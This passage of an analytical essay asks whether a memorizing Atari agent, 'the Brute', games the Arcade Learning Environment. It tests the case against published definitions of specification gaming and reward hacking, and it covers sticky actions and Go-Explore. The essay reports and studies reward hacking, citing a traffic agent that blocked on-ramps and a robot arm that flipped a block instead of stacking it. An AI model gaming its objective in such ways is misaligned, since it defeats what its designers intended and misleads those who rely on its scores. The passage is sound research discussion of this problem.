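However, the precaution doesn't exclude the Brute. The training and test sets contain different games, but within each game an agent learns and earns its score in the same deterministic environment. The Brute uses no game-specific information and needs no adjustment between games. It beat the best learning method on most of them, so on a literal reading it is an impressively general algorithm. The sequence it finds for Asterix is useless in Seaquest, but so is the policy DQN learns for Asterix, and DQN was a celebrated success on this benchmark.

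The case against the Brute therefore also needs the premise that general competency includes problems that don't repeat exactly. Machado and colleagues supply it by arguing that in most problems of interest, it is difficult or impossible to reproduce a specific sequence of states and actions, so an agent has to respond to what it observes, and a method like the Brute is unlikely to succeed outside the ALE. Castro similarly says that most reinforcement learning research aims to produce techniques that will help with difficult real-world problems, rather than superhuman video game players.

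The premise is plausible, but Bellemare and colleagues don't appear to have stated it in 2013, and informed researchers didn't treat it as obvious in 2015. That year, Hausknecht and Stone listed questions they hoped the research community would discuss, including whether an agent that memorizes several deterministic games can count as general and whether to distinguish agents that memorize from agents that don't.

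### Refusing to serve in Tennis

We can also learn what designers want from what they rule out in advance. The clearest example comes from the Atari game Tennis, which doesn't begin until the player presses the fire button to serve. According to the Farama Foundation, if the agent never serves, the screen stays the same, the agent gets no reward, and the episode never ends. The foundation lists seven other games that wait for the player to act.

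If the task in Tennis is simply to maximize points, not serving is a sensible strategy for an agent that can't win rallies. Machado and colleagues note that random play is more likely to lose points than to gain them, and that many simpler agents learn that staying put is the best policy in the short term. An agent that never serves scores zero, which is better than a negative score.

Bellemare and colleagues nevertheless used the word "degenerate" for an agent that plays forever by refusing to serve. The word suggests that they had some idea of what it means to play the game, and that an agent could fall short of that while scoring well. To deal with such cases, they allowed the ALE to end an episode after a fixed number of frames.

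This is only limited evidence of what the task was meant to be. The limit ends the episode, but an agent that never serves keeps its score of zero. When Bellemare and colleagues reported their baseline results, refusing to play still counted as the best baseline in Tennis. Their immediate problem was that an endless episode would hold up an experiment. The exclusion shows that they disliked one way of not playing, but they let its score stand once it stopped causing practical trouble.

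The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explains that the ALE also uses its own system reset, to avoid "odd situations" in which a player resets the game by pressing buttons. This too is meant to keep the experiment running properly rather than to enforce any standard of skilled play.

The designers' failure to exclude memorization is weak evidence that they permitted it, although a defender of the Brute could argue that they did exclude other unwanted behaviour. The evidence would be strong if they had tried to draw up a complete list, but they seem to have dealt with problems that would stop the software from working properly. An agent replaying a memorized sequence starts the game, plays to the end and returns a score that looks like any other, so nothing prompted anyone to exclude it.

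### Why the designers wanted the games to repeat

The designers did make one decision that directly helped the Brute when they guaranteed each game a single starting state. If they deliberately made every episode start the same way, it may seem odd to call an agent's reliance on this an exploit.

Researchers have a good reason to want deterministic software, though, that is unrelated to memorization. If an experiment gives different results each time, it is hard to tell whether a change to the algorithm made a difference. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies the sources of randomness in a version of deep Q-learning, the method behind DQN, finds that even one source can cause large differences in results, and argues for removing them. It also describes agents that memorize action sequences as naive, and presents added randomness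 in the games as a way to combat them. The paper evidently treats repeatable experiments as compatible with discouraging agents from exploiting repetition.

The later history of the ALE shows the same combination. *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7*, a release announcement, reports that the software had not been completely deterministic. Some games had their own random number generators, which took their starting values from the state of the console. This affected about 20% of the supported games to varying degrees, so the guarantee of a single start had been less reliable than its authors believed. The maintainers removed the leftover randomness, declared the emulator "100% deterministic", and in the same announcement recommended versions of the games that use sticky actions.

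Removing one kind of randomness while adding another is consistent because the two have different effects. The leftover randomness varied from game to game, and researchers couldn't control it. The new kind works the same way in every game, and researchers can reproduce it by recording the random number generator's starting value. Rerunning the whole experiment then gives identical results, even though the agent's episodes within it differ from one another.

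The deterministic start is therefore weak evidence that the designers wanted to reward memorization. They wanted the game to be repeatable, but that doesn't imply they wanted an agent to score well by replaying memorized actions. Similarly, a teacher who gives every class the same exam to make the results comparable doesn't want the second class to learn the answers from the first.

### Whether this is hindsight

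Much of the clearest evidence that the task was meant to exclude memorization dates from after the Brute. Machado and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the deterministic ALE doesn't distinguish well between robust agents and brittle ones that memorize, and they changed the environment accordingly. The Farama Foundation's current documentation treats memorization as something to avoid. One can object that none of this shows what the task was in 2013, because people often see a result and then decide they never wanted it. If a later repair is enough to prove an earlier intention, designers can disown any success they find embarrassing.

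The usual reply is that designers can't list assumptions they haven't noticed. Someone who builds a test of game-playing may assume that players will look at the game, and so never think to write it down. If only written exclusions counted, a solution could go against the designers' intentions only in ways they had foreseen. Designers normally block those ways in advance, so almost no solutions would count as unintended.

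The reply is sound, but it can justify too much, because anyone can later claim to have made an assumption without noticing it. A later fix is better evidence of what the designers originally intended if it serves a purpose they had already stated. If the ALE's maintainers had later forbidden agents to read the console's memory, that would have been a new task, because in 2013 Bellemare and colleagues offered agents the contents of memory as an alternative to the screen. Discouraging memorized sequences, by contrast, serves their original stated aim of testing general competency.

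It also matters whether the repair affects other solutions. Machado and colleagues chose sticky actions to avoid penalizing agents that don't rely on determinism, which suggests they thought they were measuring the same thing more accurately rather than setting a new challenge. Most of the ALE's original creators also took part in the repair, which strengthens the case, though people's accounts of their own past intentions aren't always reliable.

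The ALE's designers had at least partly noticed the problem. Their 2013 paper included a baseline that repeats a single action, so they knew that an agent could score points without watching the screen. By the time Hausknecht and Stone wrote in 2015, the ALE had an option to start each game after a random delay. Researchers had to switch it on, which suggests that the ALE's programmers saw the value of varied starts but did not yet consider them essential to the task. They probably underestimated how far an agent could get by memorizing alone.

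The ALE's creators most likely wanted comparisons of learning agents to test general learning ability, with points as the way to measure it. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because the premise that rules out memorization came later than the purpose it supports. Other users of the software also don't have to share the creators' intention. A researcher who looks for the highest possible score in Asterix from a fixed start, and reports it as that, has set a different task, and a memorized sequence is a good answer to it.

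## Testing the sequence against definitions of specification gaming

Some published definitions of specification gaming and reward hacking compare what a system did with what its designers wanted. Others compare two reward functions and need some adjustment to fit a deterministic game.

### What the designers asked for and what they wanted

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. A high-scoring sequence always satisfies the literal specification, because the ALE measures performance in points.

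Under a broad definition, the specification includes the reward function, any auxiliary rewards that help the agent learn, and the choice of training environment. Starting every episode of the Atari benchmark in the same state is then part of the specification, and it may be a mistake even if rewarding points is right. Someone using a narrower definition could defend the benchmark by saying that points are a sensible thing to reward.

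The second condition is harder to apply. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, and the blocks were visibly not stacked. The Brute lacks the ability that researchers would infer from its score, but its play has no visible defect, since a skilled player could have made the same moves and produced the same screens.

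Krakovna and colleagues also compare specification gaming to a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework, without learning the material. The definition can therefore cover a result that looks perfect, if people wanted it as evidence of something else.

Specification gaming also doesn't require a bug. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They say the underlying problem in such cases is a false assumption about the simulator, often about a detail the designer never considered. The ALE's determinism wasn't a bug, since programmers had worked to guarantee it. But anyone who took a high score as a sign that the player was watching the game made a false assumption.

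The definition doesn't provide a test for distinguishing gaming from welcome ingenuity. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and Move 37 at the other, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Move 37 surprised human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game against Lee Sedol. It was welcome because the specification matched what the designers wanted, which was for AlphaGo to win at Go. Whether the memorized sequence counts as gaming under the definition depends on what one decides the Atari task was.

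*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) similarly describes reward hacking as finding solutions that are literally valid but don't meet the designer's intent. It gives the example of a hypothetical agent that discovers a programming error in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. From the agent's point of view, the paper says, this is "a valid strategy like any other". The same is true of the Brute, which cannot distinguish the rules of Asterix from the game's determinism.

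They list Goodhart's law as one cause. A measure may correlate with success under ordinary conditions but stop correlating with it when a system optimizes the measure strongly. Among people who play Atari games by watching the screen, better players score higher. Few people could memorize thousands of moves timed to a fraction of a second, so memorization hardly affects this relationship. A search algorithm can memorize that many moves, so its score is a poor measure of its skill.

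Amodei and colleagues also classify reward hacking as a type of accident, which they define as harmful and unexpected behaviour. Strictly applied, this definition would exclude the Brute. Its creators expected it to memorize a game of Asterix, and the memorized game harms nobody, though it may mislead someone reading a table of scores. But Amodei and colleagues don't seem to require harm in every case, because their discussion of reward hacking also mentions agents that use glitches to win video games.

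### Two reward functions in one environment

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace the designer's intent with a second reward function. The proxy reward is the one that the agent optimizes, and the true reward measures what people want. The two are "hackable" if there are two policies, *π* and *π'*, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

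Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under the two reward functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that improves on one can never get worse on the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer, so the rewards are hackable. If the owner instead rewards the attic and bedroom equally but forgets the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable because the robot never earns more by doing something the owner likes less, though it may leave the kitchen dirty.

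This definition applies to a pair of rewards in one fixed environment, so it is hard to apply to Atari. The reward is points in both the deterministic game and the game with sticky actions. Only the dynamics differ, meaning the rules for what happens after each move. Within either version, the proxy and the true reward are the same function, so they rank all policies identically and nothing is hackable. The definition can't represent the complaint about the Brute, which is that points in one version are a poor guide to points in the other.

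### Joining the two games with a hidden coin

The two versions can be combined into a single environment, a repair that isn't from Skalse and colleagues or the other literature discussed here. Before each episode, a fair coin toss that the player can't see determines whether the game is deterministic or has sticky actions. The proxy reward counts points only in deterministic episodes, and the true reward counts them only in sticky-action episodes. This gives one environment with two different reward functions, as the definition requires.

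If *D*(*π*) is a policy's average score in the deterministic game and *S*(*π*) its average score with sticky actions, then

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(\pi) \qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} S(\pi)$$

The halves don't affect the order of the policies, so the rewards are hackable exactly when one policy does better than another in the deterministic game but worse with sticky actions.

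The coin has to be hidden. If players could see it, one could play well after heads and do nothing after tails, while another did the opposite. The two rewards would rank these players in opposite orders in almost any game, whether or not memorization was any use. Skalse and colleagues allow for this restriction because they define hackability relative to a chosen set of policies. Here the set contains policies that use only the screens so far, the player's past moves and the time since the start. It includes both memorized sequences and policies that react to the screen.

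In the catching game, for example, if the noisy version again reverses one throw in ten, a player who has memorized the order catches 10 balls in the deterministic version and an average of 9 in the noisy one. A player who watches the throws but misreads one in twenty averages 9.5 in both. The memorizer therefore gets a higher proxy reward than the watcher, 5 to 4.75, but a lower true reward, 4.5 to 4.75.

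The rewards are hackable in every game in which watching the screen beats all fixed sequences once the actions are sticky. The definition needs only one pair of policies that trade places, with each strictly better than the other in one version of the game. The best sequence for the deterministic game does at least as well there as the best watching player for the sticky game, and it does worse in the sticky game. The two might tie in the deterministic game, as they would if the watcher were perfect, and a tie doesn't meet the definition. But if the watcher deliberately plays badly in one episode out of a thousand, or out of a million if its lead in the sticky game is small, it falls just behind the sequence in the deterministic game and stays ahead in the sticky one.

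This argument proves that a suitable pair of policies exists, but not that any real program has found one. The scores published by Machado and colleagues are better evidence that real programs have. In Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909 to DQN's 3,501 in the deterministic game, but 308 to DQN's 3,123 with sticky actions. In Space Invaders, it scored 1,432 to DQN's 673 in the deterministic game, but 148 to DQN's 687 with sticky actions. In Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest, DQN was ahead both times.

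These scores rank learning algorithms rather than fixed policies, because each algorithm trained separately in each version of the game. Applying the definition strictly requires the score that the Brute's deterministic sequence would get with sticky actions, which nobody appears to have published.

The calculation also assumes that the sticky score is the true one, which is part of the dispute. For someone who wants the highest score on the deterministic cartridge, the proxy and true reward are the same, so there is nothing to hack. Even for someone who wants evidence of general ability, the sticky score is only another proxy. For example, the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle had trained with sticky actions.

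A reversal in ranking doesn't show that the winner of the deterministic game exploited its determinism. In Space Invaders, SARSA(λ) beat DQN by 723 to 673 in the deterministic game but lost by 583 to 687 with sticky actions. No one claims that SARSA(λ) memorized the game, and it may cope less well with delayed moves. The rewards are hackable because the agents' ranking changes between the two versions of the game, which can happen without any exploitation.

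Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". They prove that across all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. Almost any imperfect measure is therefore hackable, though they stress that this is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. The definition is useful for judging whether a score could mislead, but not whether a particular policy has hacked it.

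### Doing worse than a reference player

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that does classify particular policies. It starts from a base policy, which stands for the kind of behaviour that designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. The definition has two conditions. The first is that the proxy and the true reward must be positively correlated over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. This rules out absurd proxies. If someone rewarded a system for the opposite of what they wanted, the results would be bad, but it would be odd to call them reward hacking. The second condition is that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

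$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

In one experiment, a program controls a few self-driving cars in simulated traffic. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. When the cars follow a base policy that models typical human driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a program trained to maximize average speed blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about −2,280 for the base policy and −57,380 for the trained program, so this is a clear case of reward hacking.

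The hidden coin doesn't work with this definition because it fails the first condition. In every episode at least one of the two rewards is zero, so if both are positive on average, their correlation is negative. Under the definition, points in the deterministic game then don't count as a reasonable proxy for points in the sticky one, although the same event on the screen earns the same points in both. The correlation that matters here is between players' overall scores, and DQN and SARSA(λ) did about as well in one version as in the other. The natural adaptation is to assume the proxy is reasonable and apply only the second condition, with the sticky score as the true reward.

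The answer then depends on the reference player. The Brute scored 308 in Asterix with sticky actions.

| Reference player | Score in Asterix | Is the Brute's 308 reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Random button presses | 219 | No |
| A beginner | 620 | Yes |
| The best single repeated action | 650 | Yes |
| DQN | 3,123 | Yes |

These figures come from experiments with somewhat different settings. The scores for the beginner and the repeated action come from the deterministic game, though sticky actions have no effect on a player who never changes action. The differences in settings matter little to the verdicts here, except that the Brute's score is close enough to random play's to make that comparison uncertain.

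Laidlaw and colleagues would probably choose human play as the reference rather than random play. They say that designers usually imagine some typical behaviour and choose a reward that suits it, and typical behaviour in a video game is a person playing while watching the screen. On that view, the Brute was reward hacking in Asterix. But researchers use the benchmark to compare algorithms, so the best earlier algorithm is also a reasonable reference, and the definition doesn't determine which to use. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object more generally that the reference policy is a free parameter and may be very good, in which case doing worse than it isn't necessarily bad. They add that a single reference gives no scale, so a policy that falls just short of it counts the same as one that fails completely.

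Another difficulty is that the second condition doesn't require the policy to do well on the proxy. In Freeway, the Brute scored almost nothing in either version, while DQN did well in both. Relative to DQN this would be reward hacking, although the Brute played badly and gained almost nothing from determinism. Marklund and colleagues restate the definition so that the policy must beat the reference on the proxy as well as lose to it on the true reward. With DQN as the reference, the Brute then hacks the reward in only two of the five games, Asterix and Space Invaders, which are also the two in which the order reverses.

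### Results for the three possible tasks

The table applies the four definitions to a high-scoring memorized sequence under each of the three possible intended tasks. The last two rows use the adaptations described above.

| Definition | Highest score from this start | Skilled play as people meet the game | Evidence of general learning ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues: meets the letter but not the intended outcome | No | Yes, if the game varies for human players | Yes |
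| Amodei and colleagues: a literally valid solution that defeats the intent | No | Yes, if the game varies for human players | Yes, unless harm is essential |
| Skalse and colleagues: proxy and true reward rank two policies in opposite orders | Not hackable | Hackable, if a varied game gives the true score | Hackable, if the sticky score stands for ability |
| Laidlaw and colleagues: less true reward than a reference player | No, if the sequence is good enough | Depends on the reference player | Depends on the reference player |

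Under all four definitions, the sequence is not specification gaming in the first column, where people wanted only a high score. In the other columns it mostly counts as gaming, but someone must supply a true reward to apply the two formal definitions, and one of those also requires a reference player.

The middle column depends on the game, because a recording avoids a real difficulty only in games with random events, such as River Raid. Sticky actions are also an imperfect model of human play, because they delay moves throughout the game, while people mostly varied when they started.

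### Overfitting as a rival label

Someone who works in machine learning might say that the Brute has simply overfitted. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples, so it does well on those examples but worse on new ones from the same source. Researchers normally check for this by holding back some examples for a test and looking for a large gap between the training and test scores.

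This check can't work in the original ALE, because every test episode is the same as every training episode. In the catching game, a player who has memorized the order catches ten balls in both training and the test. The failure to generalize shows only if the tester changes something. If the thrower used a new random order for the test, the memorizer would catch five balls on average.

When Machado and colleagues warn about overfitting in the ALE, they mean that researchers may adjust their methods to suit the 60 games in the standard set. The Brute needs no such adjustment, so holding out some games for testing doesn't detect it.

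Amodei and colleagues draw a distinction that might help decide between the two labels. If the designers chose the wrong objective, the results will be bad "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If the objective was right but the training data were too few or poorly chosen, better data should help. More data of the same kind wouldn't help the Brute, because replaying an identical episode adds no information. This suggests the objective was wrong. But episodes with sticky actions would favour players who react to the screen, which suggests the training data were the problem.

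Both answers are reasonable because a game environment supplies the experience the agent learns from and also determines which behaviour earns a high score. Removing variation from the environment therefore made the training data less varied and the objective easier to satisfy by memorizing.

A policy can both overfit and game its specification, since overfitting concerns how the policy does in new situations and specification gaming concerns whether the score achieved its purpose. Either can also occur alone. A network that memorizes its training pictures and fails on new ones has overfitted, but it hasn't gamed the test, because its test score is low. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block gamed its reward without necessarily overfitting, because flipping the block could earn the same reward from many starting positions. If the benchmark was meant to measure general ability, the Brute's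 sequence is an example of both. It fits a single episode, and it scores high because the benchmark tests it on that same episode.

Describing the sequence only as overfitting makes it sound like an ordinary failure to learn and leaves out that the benchmark rewarded it. But the label does suggest the remedy of testing on episodes that differ from those used in training.

### Where recent work draws the lines

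Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled on one set of terms. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, but then lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking. Another category is the exploitation of bugs and unusual cases in the environment. The Brute's sequence could therefore be specification gaming in the broad sense but belong to a different one of the six categories. It fits the bug category poorly, because the repetition was a deliberate feature.

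Marklund and colleagues discuss a related idea, goal misgeneralization, in which a deployed agent pursues a goal at odds with the one its training objective encoded. For example, an agent might learn to go to the right-hand side of every level because the prize was always there in training, and keep going right after someone moves the prize. The Brute's sequence doesn't fit this description, because when a sticky action disrupts it, it continues with moves that no longer suit the situation rather than competently pursuing another goal.

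Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, treat exploiting a bug in the environment as reward hacking. They attribute such cases to designers who failed to predict which actions would earn the most reward. Like Skalse and colleagues, they compare rewards within one environment. They call a proxy reward function misspecified if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward.

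That definition is unclear when several policies are equally good under the proxy reward. In the catching game with a hidden coin, the memorizer and a perfect watcher are both optimal under the proxy reward, but only the watcher is optimal under the true reward. Whether the proxy counts as misspecified depends on which policy training produces.

Their remedy shows how the Atari case differs from most reward hacking. People compare recordings of the agent's behaviour with recordings from a reference policy and say which they prefer. The method then learns a correction to the reward for each transition (a situation, an action and the situation that follows). If the agent exploits a glitch that people dislike, the correction can lower the reward for the transitions in which it occurs.

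Correcting the score cannot distinguish a skilled player's best game from a memorized copy of it. In the deterministic Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), both go through exactly the same transitions, so any correction changes both scores by the same amount. A person comparing the two recordings would see identical games and have no reason to prefer either. Telling the two players apart requires a change to the environment, such as sticky actions.

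## Deciding whether the score stands and who is at fault

Even after calling the Brute's play specification gaming, someone compiling a table of Atari results has to decide whether its 6,909 points in Asterix belong next to DQN's 3,501, and whether anyone did something wrong in producing the Brute's score.

### The case for letting the score stand

The stated objective was points, and in a deterministic game with one starting state, no policy can outscore the best fixed sequence of actions. Searching for a fixed sequence, as the Brute does, therefore suits the objective, even though the Brute often falls short of the best one, as it did in Freeway with 1.1 points. A solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube is also a fixed list of moves, and it is no less valid because the solver could carry it out blindfolded.

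The Brute also broke no rules. It sent ordinary joystick moves through the ALE's interface, played every episode from the start, and used no information about particular games.

Finally, nobody hid how the Brute earned its points. Machado and colleagues, some of whom developed it, published a full description, including its dependence on determinism, so anyone who sees the name in a table can look up the method.

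The researchers were open about what they did, so they didn't deceive anyone, but their openness doesn't make the score a measure of skill. High scores and obedience to the rules are part of what specification gaming means, because a program that scored badly or broke the rules wouldn't have satisfied the literal specification. To show that the score is legitimate beyond being openly reported and within the rules, a defender has to argue that only the points mattered.

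### Whether a loophole matters in a benchmark

Krakovna and colleagues come close to arguing this. Someone who wants a robot to stack blocks has a problem if the robot exploits a loophole, but someone developing reinforcement learning algorithms wants agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. Krakovna and colleagues use Atari as their example and write that whether an agent exploits a loophole is "unimportant in this context". They even consider specification gaming a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach its objective.

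Krakovna and colleagues defend the score here, but they don't deny that the agent gamed the specification. The remark is brief, and their essay is about getting systems to do what people intend. They don't discuss determinism in it.

Machado and colleagues, who were also evaluating algorithms, came to the opposite view. They objected that the deterministic ALE "does not effectively distinguish" agents with robust, closed-loop policies from brittle ones that memorize. The loophole mattered to them because they were using Atari as a benchmark.

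The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Krakovna and colleagues say that the purpose of benchmarking on Atari is to find out whether algorithms can solve difficult tasks, and some loopholes leave a task difficult. An agent that circles through a series of small rewards and ignores the game's main goal may still have had to learn from the screen where the rewards are and how to reach them. Its score is then evidence about the algorithm, even if a human player would find the play pointless.

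Memorization removes much of the difficulty of a deterministic game. The Brute's crude search beat the best learning method on most games, but its performance collapsed with sticky actions. This suggests that the games were easier than they seemed, rather than that the Brute was the best general game-playing algorithm of its day. The loophole matters to a researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, but not to one who only wants to know whether it can raise a score in a fixed environment.

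### Determinism in training and at the test

In November 2018, researchers at Uber AI Labs announced an algorithm that deliberately exploits determinism and then tries to remove its dependence on it. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported record scores on two Atari games that most learning algorithms had played poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of precise moves between rewards, so an agent that begins by moving at random has almost nothing to learn from. In Pitfall, many actions lose a few points, so most algorithms learn to stand still.

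In the first phase of the method that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe in *Go-Explore*, the program shrinks each screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that shrink to the same picture as the same place. It stores the best route found so far to each place it has reached. It then repeatedly picks a stored place, returns there, makes random moves for 100 steps, and stores any new places or better routes it finds. Because the game is deterministic, the program could return by replaying the stored moves, though restoring a saved copy of the game is faster.

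This phase ends with a stored route, a list of moves as open-loop as the Brute's. The second phase trains a neural network to score as well as that route in a game with noise. The network starts near the end of the route and practises until it earns at least as many points from there as the route did. Then it starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. It doesn't have to copy the route, and it sometimes finds a better one.

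Ecoffet and colleagues defend the first phase by pointing to how people are likely to use reinforcement learning. Learning directly on a robot is slow and can damage it, so most training happens in a simulator, which programmers can usually make deterministic. If the finished policy works reliably despite noise, they see "no principled reason to care" whether training began without it.

Irpan raised two objections in a blog post on the day of the announcement. One concerned the test, in which Go-Explore's networks had faced only a random wait of up to 30 steps at the start of each game, while the best earlier method, which the announcement used for comparison, had also coped with sticky actions. Irpan thought retraining the networks with sticky actions and reporting the new scores would easily fix this.

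Lehman and colleagues did so in two notes they added to the announcement in December. They said they hadn't been aware of a shift towards sticky actions. They first tested the existing networks with sticky actions, then trained new ones to handle them. The table gives average scores. "Domain knowledge" means that the first phase used facts such as the character's position and the current room, which the programmers' code extracted from the screen.

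| Test | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | Pitfall, domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wait at the start | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Sticky actions, without training for them | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Sticky actions, after training for them | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

The previous best averages were 11,347 in Montezuma's Revenge and zero in Pitfall, so every figure in the table is a record. But the second row supports Irpan's complaint. The networks with domain knowledge lost about 85% of their score in Montezuma's Revenge when tested with sticky actions, so the original score had depended heavily on exact timing. Training with sticky actions recovered much of the loss. In their 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues combined both kinds of noise and reported averages of 43,763 and 666,474 in Montezuma's Revenge and 59,494 in Pitfall. A program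 can therefore use determinism to find a solution and still produce a policy that works without it.

Irpan's other objection was that Go-Explore trained in conditions that competing programs never had. It needed a game that either repeats exactly or lets the program start from any point. He cited research on simulated robots in which a wider range of starting states improved results more than almost any change of algorithm.

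He also doubted that a solution from a deterministic game would always work once noise was added, and gave the example of an archery game with two targets. One has a tiny bullseye worth 100 points, and the other has a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the best policy is to aim at the tiny one. Suppose a strong wind means the archer hits the tiny bullseye one time in five and the wide one four times in five. Aiming at the tiny one then earns an average of 20 points per arrow and aiming at the wide one earns 40, so the first phase has found the wrong plan. A network in the second phase can switch to the wide target, but it must match the stored route's 100 points before it can move on to an earlier start, and the wide target gives only 50.

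It isn't clear how often this happens on Atari. When Ecoffet and colleagues trained from a single stored route that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, only 40% of attempts succeeded. All five attempts succeeded when each used ten routes. Routes that depend on unrepeatable luck could explain some of the failures, but so could the general instability of training.

Better test scores can't resolve the objection about training, and Lehman and colleagues didn't claim they did. They proposed two benchmarks, one with noise only at test time and one with noise in training as well, and limited their claims to the first. They said the Montezuma's Revenge record on the second benchmark belonged to Random Network Distillation, a method that gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

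They also believed that few people had considered the difference before. That may be true of the field, but in 2017 Machado and colleagues had recommended using sticky actions in both training and evaluation, and scoring agents on their last episodes of training instead of in a separate test. Under those rules, a program can't train in a deterministic game and then be scored in a noisy one.

*First return, then explore* (2020), a follow-up paper, responds to the objection more directly. It presents a version of Go-Explore that trains a network to travel back to a chosen place while it is still exploring, so the program doesn't have to replay stored moves. With domain knowledge, this version beat both the previous best algorithms and human players on the two games. Some limits remain, because in a noisy game even the best player may be unable to repeat a lucky sequence. Ecoffet and colleagues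 point out that in poker, no sequence of actions reliably leads to a hand with two aces.

Go-Explore used determinism at a different stage from the Brute. Its networks were scored in games that varied, while the Brute was scored in a test that repeated its training exactly.

### Where a stored sequence does the job

Some real tasks do repeat. In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest*, the games researcher Julian Togelius suggests that Go-Explore could help teach robots to navigate a warehouse if the layout stays the same. But he thinks the method "throws the whole RL problem overboard" and simply searches.

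Even in a warehouse, conditions repeat only roughly. The shelves stay put, but wheels slip and robots get in each other's way, so a robot following a fixed list of wheel turns would slowly drift off course. It could memorize a route but would still need sensors to follow it. In the same article, Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI lists determinism among the assumptions that hold in simulators but fail in the real world. Another is that the world stands still while the agent works out its next move.

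A factory machine that cuts the same part from identical blanks comes closer. It can follow a stored program all day, although a low-level controller usually corrects its position, as in the simulated robots that Raffin and colleagues moved with fixed waves.

Exact repetition is most common inside computers. Go-Explore found an obscure bug while exploring Montezuma's Revenge, and Ecoffet and colleagues mention that finding bugs this way is commercially valuable. To fix a bug, a programmer needs a list of button presses that triggers it every time. A skilled player who reacts to the screen and triggers it now and then would be less useful. Here the stored sequence is what people want, so the stated objective matches the intended one.

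A benchmark of learning agents could have been like this if its users had wanted recordings. But the evidence about the ALE's purpose suggests that they mostly wanted to know which algorithms learn well, and a recording is poor evidence of that.

### How the ALE's makers responded

Machado and colleagues, who knew the ALE benchmark best, used the Brute to demonstrate a weakness in it and then released a new version with sticky actions. They didn't ask anyone to withdraw the Brute's scores or argue that such algorithms were improper.

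By then, other researchers were adding noise in several ways, and Machado and colleagues complained that this made results hard to compare. So part of the old benchmark's fault was that it had no common rule about noise.

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone considered whether the ALE should replace some of the agent's moves with random ones. Reporting each replacement to the agent would require a more complicated interface for every algorithm, but not reporting it might leave the agent without important information. They concluded that the least bad option might be to agree on a standard amount of noise and rely on researchers to add and report it themselves. They saw the same difficulty with repeated actions, although these did less harm to agents that didn't memorize. Machado and colleagues built the noise into the software, so researchers didn't have to add it themselves.

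According to the Farama Foundation, sticky actions have been on by default in the ALE since version 0.5.0, with a probability of 0.25. But the ALE now offers several ways to start a game, and their defaults differ.

| How the researcher starts the game | Default chance of repeating the previous action |
|---|---|
| Environment with a name ending in "v5" | 0.25 |
| Environment with a name ending in "NoFrameskip-v4" | 0 |
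| Interface for running many copies of a game at once | 0 |

The first two rows are what remained after the maintainers cut the number of ready-made environments from 960 to 210 in version 0.11, released in April 2025. The Farama Foundation says that v5 follows the practices Machado and colleagues recommended, and that NoFrameskip-v4 is the most popular environment. The third row comes from the foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, which covers an experimental interface that version 0.11 introduced to speed up training.

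The most popular version of the repaired benchmark is therefore still deterministic by default. That doesn't prove most published scores come from deterministic games, because researchers can turn on sticky actions or add random waits. The default also helps anyone comparing a new agent with older results. The foundation warns that sticky actions can lower an agent's performance and advises people to check the settings before comparing training graphs.

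These defaults affect how much a researcher can blame on the benchmark. In 2013, someone who installed the ALE got a deterministic game without choosing it. Today the documentation warns about memorization, and one setting prevents it. A researcher who leaves that setting at zero and reports the score as evidence of skill has less of an excuse.

### A flawed benchmark and a gamed one

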